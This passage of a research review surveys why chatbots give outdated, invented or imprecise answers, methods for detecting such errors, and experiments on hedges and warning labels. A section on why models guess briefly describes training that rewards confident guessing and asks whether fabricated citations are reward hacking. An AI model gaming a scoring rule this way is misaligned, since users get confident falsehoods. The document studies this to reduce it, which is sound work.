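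Some decisions not to check were sensible. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had written "GPT-4" where the paper discussed GPT-4V, a related model, but left it because the difference didn't matter for the task. The same participant did check where the paper's data came from, which was central to the work.

Other decisions were riskier. One participant who had received inaccurate quotations before checked one quotation, found it in the paper, and accepted the next two without checking them. If a chatbot gets one quotation in five wrong, a single check will find no error four times in five. Six participants postponed checking until they needed the information for their own writing, when they may have forgotten which details came from the chatbot.

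Even careful checks could fail, and each was suited to only some kinds of error.

| Check | Error it can expose | What went wrong for a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the link or search for the reference | Fabricated source | Links led to missing or different pages |
| Search the source for the claim's wording | Misattribution | The chatbot had rephrased the passage, so the search found nothing |
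| Ask the chatbot for better sources | Missing or weak source | Three further requests produced fabricated references and the same two links |
| Rely on another tool's description of a paper | Misdescribed source | The tool wrongly labelled a study a systematic review, and the participant discarded it |

The second failure could lead a user to reject a true claim, because a paper can discuss an idea without using the exact phrase the user searches for. One participant avoided this by shortening the search from "mind perception theory" to "mind perception", which did appear in the paper.

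These observations probably overstate how often people check. Visani Scozzi and colleagues chose tasks that gave participants something to verify, and all the participants were academics, whose work depends on accurate sources. People thinking aloud also report deliberate decisions better than quick ones, so the researchers could not observe most of the moments when someone accepted an answer without checking it. The study used chatbots from the time of GPT-4o, and newer ones may produce fewer dead links and invented references.

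Participants paid the least attention to outdated information. Visani Scozzi and colleagues write that participants did not seem consciously aware of the problems that old or incomplete training data can cause. Participants asked whether a source existed, was reputable and was relevant. Some looked at its year of publication, but they took the year as a sign of the source's authority. A ten-year-old paper in a leading journal could pass all these checks even if later research had overturned its main result.

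## What a model can tell about its own likely error

People seldom think about whether information is old, and they miss well-written fabrications, so it would help if the chatbot marked the likely kind of error. A warning such as "this figure may be out of date" is a typed signal because it names the kind of error, which a general warning such as "I can make mistakes" doesn't do. To give a typed signal, a system must be able to estimate what is likely to be wrong before anyone has checked the answer. It can base that estimate on the model's behaviour and internal workings, or on outside evidence such as the dates of web pages.

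### Disagreement among repeated answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn, but even a reader who didn't know this could tell that at least two were fabricated because they differ.

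Semantic entropy turns such disagreement into a number. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a model answer each question ten times. A program then grouped answers that implied each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. If p_i is the share of answers in group i, the simplest version of the measure is:

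H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + ...)

Suppose someone asks ten times for the current population of the city in the first section, where the right answer is 347,200.

| Ten answers | Size of each group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 318,500 every time, in different words | 10 | 0 |
| 347,200 six times, 318,500 three times, 352,900 once | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten different invented figures | 1 each | 2.30 |

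Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of tasks and models. Its average AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. They used old models, such as Llama 2, but the method does not depend on anything specific to them.

The method can also flag single claims in a longer text. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer those questions again. Checking claims separately suits chatbot answers in which one sentence is fabricated and the next is merely out of date.

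### Errors that never vary

The method's main weakness, shown in the first row of the table, is that it misses errors the model repeats every time. The old census count is wrong, but it gets the lowest possible entropy because the model's answers all agree. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) raises the same problem for checks that look for contradictions within an answer, since many false answers contain none.

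In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder errors are to detect when a model repeats them. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all meant the same as the first. They tested several detectors on four open-weight models, using trivia and science questions.

| Detector | AUC for errors that vary | AUC for self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
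| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability the model assigns to its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, with a second model's internal state added | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to do worse on self-consistent errors, since their entropy is about zero and some right answers vary. The other detectors also got worse, which is more informative because it means that these errors resemble right answers inside the model too. Larger models made fewer errors that varied but about as many self-consistent ones, so disagreement between a model's answers to the same question may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

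Tan and colleagues did not separate outdated errors from fabricated ones. Outdated answers are likely to be consistent, though, because hundreds of old pages may repeat the same figure. Invented details should vary more, since the training text does less to make one invention more likely than another.

A second model helps because different models rarely give the same wrong answer consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Like asking several chatbots the same question, using a second model probably helps less with outdated facts.

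### Signals inside the model

The classifiers in that table take a network's activations as input, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers train the classifiers on answers already marked right or wrong. The classifiers add little delay, while semantic entropy requires the model to generate many extra answers, which *Decoding Memories* (2025) describes as a drawback.

These classifiers can fail on material unlike their training examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, trained one on the activations of Llama-2 7B. Its accuracy was 76 percent on the dataset it had learned from, but 52 percent on news summaries and 50 percent on real search questions, which is no better than chance. (The paper reports the same figures for news summaries and search questions with its second model, Vicuna, which looks like a copying error.) The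 classifiers tested by Tan and colleagues transferred better to a new dataset, perhaps because both datasets consisted of short factual questions.

Activations are also the most promising internal source for a signal that distinguishes types of error. A developer might train a classifier on the different traces that Elbadry and colleagues found for past and invented office-holders. To be useful in a chatbot, the classifier would have to work on new subjects and on the developer's current model.

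### Whether another wording brings out the right answer

Kim and colleagues examined consistency across wordings in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, published in October 2026. They applied the rephrasing test from the first section to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using up to 30 wordings and different instructions and degrees of randomness. An error that some version corrects (a semantic illusion) points to knowledge used inconsistently, and one that no version corrects (a confabulation) to knowledge that is missing or inaccessible. If the model never gave the right answer but expressed uncertainty at least once, the error went into a third group. (Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, which is nearly the opposite.)

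Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The table gives each group's size and the average results for the seven methods that rely on uncertainty estimates. "Invited" means one of the instructions told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

| Type of wrong answer | Share, not invited | Share, invited | Missed, not invited | Missed, invited | Corrected once detected, not invited |
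|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge used inconsistently | 62% | 64% | 36% | 36% | 30% |
| Knowledge inaccessible | 36% | 4% | 34% | 50% | 4% |
| Uncertainty expressed | 2% | 32% | 23% | 31% | 0% |

The clearest result is that methods that add outside knowledge corrected more confabulations, about 20 percent, than uncertainty detectors did. Detectors can help a model use what it has learned, but they can't add missing knowledge. The rise in missed confabulations from 34 to 50 percent is less certain, because the seven methods differed from one another by more than that and few confabulations remained after the invitation.

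The invitation seems very effective, since it moved most of the confabulations into the uncertain group. However, an answer counted as uncertain if it expressed doubt even once, in any wording. The figures also cover only questions the model had got wrong, so they don't show how many right answers the same invitation would have turned into "I don't know".

The rewording test separates two causes of outdated answers. If an event happened after the training text ended, no rewording can produce the newer fact, so the chatbot has to search. If the model learned the newer fact but usually gives the older one, another wording may produce it. But only someone who already has the right answer can recognise it among the responses, so developers can use the test to diagnose errors, but a chatbot can't use it to flag them as it answers.

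### Stated confidence at the edge of a model's knowledge

A simpler approach is to ask the model how sure it is. According to research cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Users most need a warning when the chatbot lacks the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, September 2026) tests this situation with 3,000 questions, split evenly among four categories.

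| Category | What the model lacks | Unhedged right answers, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entities | Anything to know, since the person, place or work doesn't exist | 0%, by design |
| Events after the cutoff | News from after its training text ended | 4.8% |
| Very obscure facts | Probably a reliable memory of the fact | 23.6% |
| Documents with a value removed | The value the question asks for | 0%, by design |

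Şenol and colleagues ran the main comparison on 14 models in early August 2026, with web search and reasoning turned off. A program labelled each answer as declined, hedged, or unhedged and either right or wrong. The model then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the unhedged answers into ten bands of confidence and averaged the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model gives a confidence of 90 for each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, its calibration error is 0.30.

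| Model | Declined or hedged | Unhedged and wrong | Unhedged and right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 10% | 0.14 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 3% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 32% | 10% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 4% | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 49% | 9% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 54% | 9% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28% | 63% | 9% | 0.37 |

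These are among the latest calibration results for 2026 models, and they vary widely. About 9 percent of Gemma's unhedged answers were right, so its calibration error of 0.74 implies an average stated confidence between 66 and 83 percent. Claude 5 Sonnet's stated confidence would be a far better guide to which answers need checking. Models that declined more often were not reliably better calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or hedged most often but had only middling calibration, while GPT-5.4 mini answered nearly everything and had the second-lowest calibration error of the 14 models.

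The errors would be smaller on everyday questions, because half of the test has no right answer and any confidence in an answer there counts as error. Reasoning might also improve the results, and the main comparison has no model as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Labels from two people on 560 of the answers showed that the labelling program had understated how often models declined or hedged. It did so by 14 points on average, and by less for the Claude models than for the others. The Claude models' real lead is therefore smaller than the table shows, although they kept the top four places when Şenol and colleagues recalculated the overall scores from the human labels.

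The category for events after the cutoff comes closest to testing for outdated answers, but it does not separate them from invented ones. Models that did well on these events also did well on fabricated entities (a correlation of 0.95). This looks like a general tendency to decline to answer, which gives a user reason to be careful but does not show whether to check the date or the source.

### Checking sources

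It is easier to establish whether a reference exists by checking outside the model. A chatbot can look up each title in a scholarly index before showing the reference to the user. It should check that the title matches, not just that the link opens, because Linardon found that a fabricated reference can carry a valid identifier.

The comparison needs to allow for some spelling mistakes, but allowing for them can cause other errors. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, needed questions about works that don't exist, and so searched four indexes for each candidate title, including near matches. A second check, which compared meanings, treated three of six pairs of related but different papers as the same. This was harmless because Naboulsi only had to discard the doubtful candidates. A chatbot using an equally loose match could approve an invented article because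 it resembles a real one.

Naboulsi used a language model with web access to judge citations. When its searches worked badly, the model failed to confirm real works and tended to call them fabricated. A careful system would therefore report that it could not find the source, not that the source is invented.

A user's request for citations is itself a sign that a chatbot may fabricate. In Naboulsi's experiments on 12 versions of open-weight models, asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the versions trained as assistants but not in those trained only to predict text. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points, and a control request for a longer answer did not account for the difference. A chatbot could therefore look up references whenever a user asks for sources, without estimating its own confidence.

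None of this catches a claim attributed to a real source that doesn't support it. To catch that, the system has to compare the claim with the text of the page. In 259 of the documents used by Şenol and colleagues, models declined to answer or hedged 97 percent of the time when the requested value was missing, and gave it correctly 99 percent of the time after the researchers restored it. This is encouraging, but the word "[REDACTED]" marked the gap, and an ordinary web page has no such marker where a figure is missing.

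### Checking dates

An outdated answer may leave no trace in the model's confidence, so the best clues are dates. The system has to recognise that the answer can change, estimate how quickly, and compare that with the age of its evidence. If changes come at random, about once every k years, the chance that a fact has changed after y years is:

1 − e^(−y/k)

For evidence that is 18 months old, this gives a 31 percent chance that the answer has changed for a head of government who serves four years on average, and a 63 percent chance for a football coach who lasts 18 months on average. For a capital city, the chance is close to zero. Elections and annual statistics follow a timetable, so the system should use that instead.

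If the chatbot has not searched, the age of its evidence depends on its training cutoff. The developer should supply that date, because models often get their own cutoff wrong, and the effective cutoff can be much earlier for a subject that few pages cover. If the chatbot has searched, it can estimate the age of its evidence from the dates on the pages. Those dates would have flagged Copilot's answer about the vaccine trial, but not ChatGPT's answer about the pope, which cited a current page. To catch errors like that one, a system would also have to check the answer against the page.

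The hardest part is often recognising that a question depends on time. This is obvious from "Who is the pope now?", but not from the question about blood lead levels in the first section. Pages can also lack a date or show only the date of their last edit. Date checks can therefore identify answers that may be outdated, but cannot prove that they are.

### The spread around a rough answer

Semantic entropy can wrongly flag imprecise answers as fabrications. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. These answers are compatible, but the method grouped them separately because the year alone doesn't imply the day, so it flagged a fabrication.

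When the answers are numbers, the distance between them is more useful than semantic entropy. If ten attempts give populations between 290,000 and 310,000, the model has probably learned the rough size of the city but not the exact figure. If they range from 80,000 to 900,000, it is probably guessing. Semantic entropy could be 2.30 in both cases, because all ten figures differ. A chatbot could report the first set as "about 300,000" and decline to give a figure for the second.

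This method still needs testing as a way to distinguish kinds of error. A narrow spread shows only that the model's answers are consistent, and they could all be close to the old census count. The method also fails if the model rounds to 300,000 every time. It doesn't help with omissions, which make up much of imprecision, because ten explanations of a tax rule can all leave out the same exception.

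### Why models guess anyway

Even a model with good signals of its own uncertainty may guess if its training rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, trace the problem to two stages. In the first, a model learns to predict text but can't use patterns to work out arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. *Innovation* (2026) discusses a similar earlier result, in which a calibrated model invents facts at roughly the rate at which facts are missing from its training text. These proofs assume that the training text is error-free, so they explain fabrication much better than outdated answers.

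In the second stage, developers refine the model and judge it by tests. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. A guess is worth p points on average and declining is worth 0, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday pays. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then:

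p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the test can set the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess with p = 20% | Guess with p = 60% | Guess with p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.20 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

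The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75 percent as 2, but its formula gives 3. The instructions would state the penalty, so that a model could guess in an exam and decline to answer when a mistake would be serious.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, includes a trial with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and declined to give a final answer if its two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so this improvement would lower their scores in a ranking by accuracy.

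The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from test scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also points to training on human preferences, which rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. New scoring rules for public tests would not remove that incentive. Naboulsi looked for signs that training rewards fabricated citations and concluded "possibly, but not proven". Fabrication did not rise most where the incentive should have been strongest, and models may be following the instruction to cite something. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence that incentives matter. Models trained with a moderate reward for "I don't know", especially the larger ones, gave significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

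Others object that better scoring can't eliminate hallucination, because a proof by Xu and colleagues shows that no language model can be right about every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* responds that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can decline when it is uncertain. This response works well for the birthday, where the model's answers disagreed, but it works poorly for the old census count, because a model that gives 318,500 every time with high confidence would not decline under any penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed scoring also has no separate category for a rough answer.

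### What can be flagged now

Systems are most reliable at flagging references they can't verify, provided they compare titles and authors and report failed searches. They can also warn that an answer relies on old evidence when the question is clearly about something that changes and the date of the evidence is available. This requires simple date comparisons, but the accuracy of these warnings in ordinary chats has not yet been measured.

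Signals of general uncertainty are useful for deciding when to search or decline to answer, but they make poor warning labels for individual answers. Suppose a detector catches 70 percent of wrong answers and wrongly flags 25 percent of right ones, which is about what an AUC of 0.79 allows. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 70 of them along with 225 right answers, so about three in four warnings are false alarms. The share of warnings that are false alarms grows as models make fewer errors.

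Systems can't yet reliably flag an invented fact that the model repeats consistently and gives no source for, or an outdated fact in the answer to a question that doesn't seem to depend on time. They also can't reliably flag an explanation that leaves out something the user needed, because what the user needed depends on what they meant to do with the explanation.

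## How an answer should signal the likely kind of error

A system that correctly estimates what is wrong with an answer helps only if its signal changes what the user does next. Researchers have tested explanations, links, hedges and highlighted words as signals. Most of these show at best that an answer may be wrong, so users still have to work out what is wrong with it.

### Explanations and links

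In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Participants agreed when Theta was right | Participants agreed when Theta was wrong |
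|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. When answers came without an explanation or links, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

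Whether links work better alone or with an explanation depends on how often the system is right. At Theta's accuracy of 50 percent, participants would answer 52.6 percent of questions correctly with links alone and 51.5 percent with both. If the system were right 90 percent of the time and people behaved the same way, they would answer 69.2 percent correctly with links alone and 74.2 percent with both. An accurate chatbot should therefore probably explain its answers, although explanations make its remaining errors harder to catch.

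Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had links but didn't open them. Some of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to click. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. All the links in the experiment led to real, relevant pages. An invented or irrelevant link could well reassure people without helping them.

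Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it was consistent. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions. That would help with some careless or invented answers but less with outdated figures, which rarely contradict the text around them.

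In a preliminary study, 16 people questioned ChatGPT further about its answers. They changed their own answers in only 3 of 47 tasks, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8. Questioning the chatbot is therefore a poor substitute for an answer that signals its likely errors.

### Hedges

An earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), tested how hedges affected 404 people answering eight medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine that was right half the time. For two groups, half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones began with a hedge. Everyone could also search the web.

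| Group | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Hedges such as "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No access to the system | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. People did best without the system, and these hedges undid most of the harm it had caused. They gave no information about which answers were wrong, so they may have worked by making people more careful in general.

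Participants supplied their own reasons for the hedges. Of the 186 who saw them, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting pages. A few thought it was trying to seem human or avoid legal liability. A person who interpreted the hedges in any of these ways would still not know whether to look for a newer figure or check that a report exists.

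### Highlighted words and doubtful steps

A signal can also show which parts of an answer are uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three kinds of uncertainty signal against no signal. They gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. A third saw the answer with words shaded red if the model had given them a low probability.

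Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 percent. The diagram left agreement about the same but made people check less. They opened links on 32 percent of questions and searched the web on 25 percent, compared with 56 and 34 percent without a signal. Accuracy was between 62 and 66 percent in all four groups, with no significant differences.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, the diagram could be harmful when the model is confidently wrong. Shading has a similar weakness, because it leaves an outdated figure unmarked if the model gave that figure high probability. The three displays used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether the level of detail or something else caused the differences in results.

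Adding reasons for the doubt may not be enough either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people saw only how certain an AI was of its verdict, some also saw reasons for the verdict, and some saw reasons for its level of certainty. Their average confidence in their own decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively. However, people were slightly more confident when the AI was more certain.

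An answer that signals uncertainty may still not tell users what to do about it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who plan nurses' shifts tried a program that forecast staff absences and showed how uncertain each forecast was. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" and nine participants wanted explanations. An experienced planner saw little use in the uncertainty information, but also said that high uncertainty about a day's absences would be a reason to plan for spare staff. The planner knew the job well enough to turn a vague warning into a decision, but someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often can't.

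### Naming the problem and the next step

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the trial closest to a test of typed signals. Their tool marks and ranks doubtful passages in a long answer. A card for each passage explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as searching the web for a date or asking the model to clarify a vague term. Eighteen people used the tool on one answer and, on another, a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both used the same method to estimate whether a statement was supported.

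Participants could make five checks per answer, as if preparing background material for a teammate.

| Average result | With cards | With support labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Checks spent on text that contained no error | 0.13 of 5 | 1.75 of 5 |
| Correct judgements about the checked text | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The differences in time and wasted checks were statistically significant, but the difference in correct judgements was not. People took the card's main suggestion in only 43 of 90 checks, so the suggested action can't fully explain the differences. Ten participants said the tool helped them phrase a question or know what to look for on a page. One card suggested that a location might be confused with another, which was enough for a participant to see what to check. Another participant complained about the simpler labels: "You say this sentence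 is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?"

This result supports naming the problem, but the tool also ranked the passages and marked smaller pieces of text, and either feature could have saved the time. The tool did not sort errors into outdated, fabricated and imprecise ones. The answers were about people's lives, historical events and scientific ideas, where facts go out of date less often than prices or the names of office-holders do.

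### Teaching users instead

If users knew which errors to expect, answers would need fewer signals. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues tested a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on hallucinations with 19 high-school students at a summer programme in June 2025. The lesson covered knowledge cutoffs, how predicting words can produce sources that don't exist, and ways of checking. Students answered questions about current events and collected ten links for a debate, both before and after the lesson.

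| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Could describe the knowledge cutoff | 1 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| Accepted a chatbot's answer about current events without checking | 9 | 1 |
| Could describe how word prediction leads to invented sources | 3 | 18 |
| Handed in at least one source that did not exist | 7 | 4 |

The students learned about both kinds of error, but their behaviour changed much more for current events. Three of the four who still handed in nonexistent sources had checked their answers about current events. Li and colleagues think this is partly because looking up one fact takes less effort than opening ten links. Students had also seen the correct answers to the first current-events exercise, but nobody had told them which of their links were bad. One student gave "Last time, LLM lied to me" as the reason for switching to Google.

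The study had no comparison group and measured behaviour only on the day of the lesson. The second current-events exercise had two questions instead of four, so students had fewer chances to make a mistake. Even so, the study suggests that knowing about a kind of error isn't enough when checking for it is tedious. A chatbot could look up the ten sources itself.

Students also seemed to respond to the chatbots' wording. In the first current-events exercise, they checked 3 of the 16 answers that gave no sign of doubt, 3 of the 6 that implied a knowledge cutoff and 3 of the 4 that recommended checking. An implied cutoff signals that the answer may be out of date, while a recommendation to check doesn't specify the likely kind of error, but these ten answers are far too few to show which works better.

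### The standing notice and written guidance

The major chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should double-check. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, users still often accept wrong answers without much thought. Before the lesson in the classroom study, all 19 students agreed that language models can produce inaccurate information, but 9 then accepted answers without checking them. A warning helped people spot false answers in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, but most of the answers in that experiment were false. In everyday use, the same notice appears whether a chatbot correctly names a capital city or invents a court case, so it can't help users tell which answer is wrong.

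In its guidance for designers of AI products, Microsoft recommends hedges within the answer, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" or "I am 60% confident that…", and cites the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users. Unlike the standing notice, such a hedge applies to one answer, but it doesn't show whether the doubt is about the date, the precision or the source.

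Users mostly ask for general signals too. When Ryser and colleagues asked survey participants for suggestions, 16 percent wanted clear warnings about uncertainty, and several wanted a confidence score. One asked for "a prominent indication that hallucinations may occur", which is close to what chatbots already display. The most common request, from 20 percent, was for consistent citations, which would help people check answers more than general warnings would, provided they open them.

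### One answer, three signals

An answer can itself signal which kind of error is likely. If a chatbot would otherwise reply, "The city has 318,500 inhabitants," the best rewrite depends on the information the system has about that figure.

| What the system knows | Rewritten answer | Check it prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The figure comes from the 2016 census | "318,500 as of the 2016 census. Look for a newer estimate from the statistics office." | Find a newer source |
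| Repeated answers range from 310,000 to 350,000 | "Roughly 310,000 to 350,000. The statistics office should have an exact figure." | Look up the exact figure, if it matters |
| A search found no page that gives the figure | "318,500, but I found no source for this figure. Don't cite it unless you find one." | Find a source or drop the figure |

All three rewrites are accurate even though 318,500 is no longer the population. The date is correct, the range includes the current estimate of 347,200, and the last version reports a failed search without claiming that the figure is false.

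An answer should signal the likely kind of error next to the claim it concerns, because the same answer can contain both an outdated figure and an invented report. A general label at the end would leave the user guessing which part is doubtful.

Correcting an error is better than signaling that one is likely. If the chatbot can search and finds the new estimate, it should give 347,200 with its date. If it finds that a cited page doesn't contain the figure, it should remove the citation or look for a better one. Typed signals are for the doubts that remain after the chatbot has done the checks it can do easily.

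### How much time a typed signal could save

Suppose a user has 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Each wrong answer contains one imprecise, outdated or fabricated claim. Each kind of error has its own two-minute check, which always catches that kind and no other. Running all three checks on every answer takes 600 minutes and catches all 20 errors.

Now suppose every answer comes with a signal of its most likely kind of error, and the signal is right for 80 percent of the wrong answers. A user who runs only the check for that kind of error spends 200 minutes and catches 16 errors. Finding the other 4 would take another 400 minutes, or 100 minutes each. The extra checks may be worthwhile for a legal filing but probably not for a pub quiz.

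Besides checking everything, a user could run the same check on every answer or rely on a general warning that appears on only some answers, so the typed signal should be compared with these options too. The table assumes that half of the errors are of the most common kind. For the general warning, it uses the detector from the previous section, which catches 70 percent of wrong answers and wrongly flags 25 percent of right ones. The detector would flag 34 of the 100 answers, 14 of them wrong.

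| Strategy | Minutes | Errors caught | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three checks on every answer | 600 | 20 | 30 |
| The check for the most common kind, on every answer | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| The check the typed signal suggests, on every answer | 200 | 16 | 12.5 |
| All three checks on answers with a general warning | 204 | 14 | 14.6 |
| The suggested check, only on answers with a warning | 68 | 11.2 | 6.1 |

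A warning that appears only on some answers and doesn't name the kind of error helps nearly as much as a signal on every answer that names the likely kind. The warning lets users skip checking 66 answers, which saves about as much time as skipping two of the three checks on every answer. Combining the two works best. A signal on every answer is useful only if it names the right kind of error more than half the time, because the most common kind accounts for half the errors here and users could simply check for that kind every time.

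The 80 percent figure and the perfect success of each check are both assumptions. In the trial by Mei and colleagues, a check with the cards took about 2.7 minutes, and people then judged the text correctly 72.5 percent of the time. If people caught only 72.5 percent of the errors they checked for, they would find 11.6 errors instead of 16 with the directed check and 14.5 instead of 20 with all three checks, so they would still find 80 percent as many with the directed check alone.

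People may also check an answer and still keep the wrong one. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 percent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but the chatbot's answer, which they had usually seen first, still influenced their judgement. Visiting more outside web pages did not predict better accuracy. A signal that appears after the answer may also fail to correct the reader's judgement, which is a reason to give a figure's date, or say that its source is missing, in the same sentence as the figure.

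### Objections

A label that warns of the wrong kind of error could falsely reassure readers. Someone who reads that a figure may be out of date, and then finds the same figure on a recent page, may stop checking and never notice that the report cited beside it doesn't exist. Unmarked text carries a similar risk. One participant in Mei and colleagues' trial said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

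In the worked example, though, most of the comfort is justified. After the directed checks, the user accepts 84 answers, of which 4 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20 to about 5 percent. If the labels named the right kind of error only half the time, it would still fall to 11 percent. Data from Kim, Liao and colleagues also show no general tendency to trust unhedged answers more. When the system was wrong and didn't hedge, people who saw first-person hedges on other answers were right 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent both for people who saw impersonal hedges and for people who never saw hedges. People might behave differently after months with labels that are usually right. For important decisions, they should run the other checks too.

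Users may also learn to ignore frequent warnings, since most of the detector's warnings are false alarms. This is a serious problem for any explicit warning, including "this may be out of date". It matters less for a date or a range, because "318,500 as of the 2016 census" is useful whether or not the population has changed. A chatbot could include dates routinely and save explicit warnings for when a search has failed or the user is about to rely on the answer.

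There is stronger evidence that hedging makes a chatbot less useful. First-person hedges lowered people's stated willingness to use the search engine from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. They also slightly lowered people's accuracy when the system was right, from 92.2 to 89.2 percent, but raised it from 43.6 to 52.0 percent when the system was wrong. Based on these figures, hedges placed without regard to correctness would lower accuracy overall once a system is right more than about 74 percent of the time. Current chatbots exceed that on many everyday questions.

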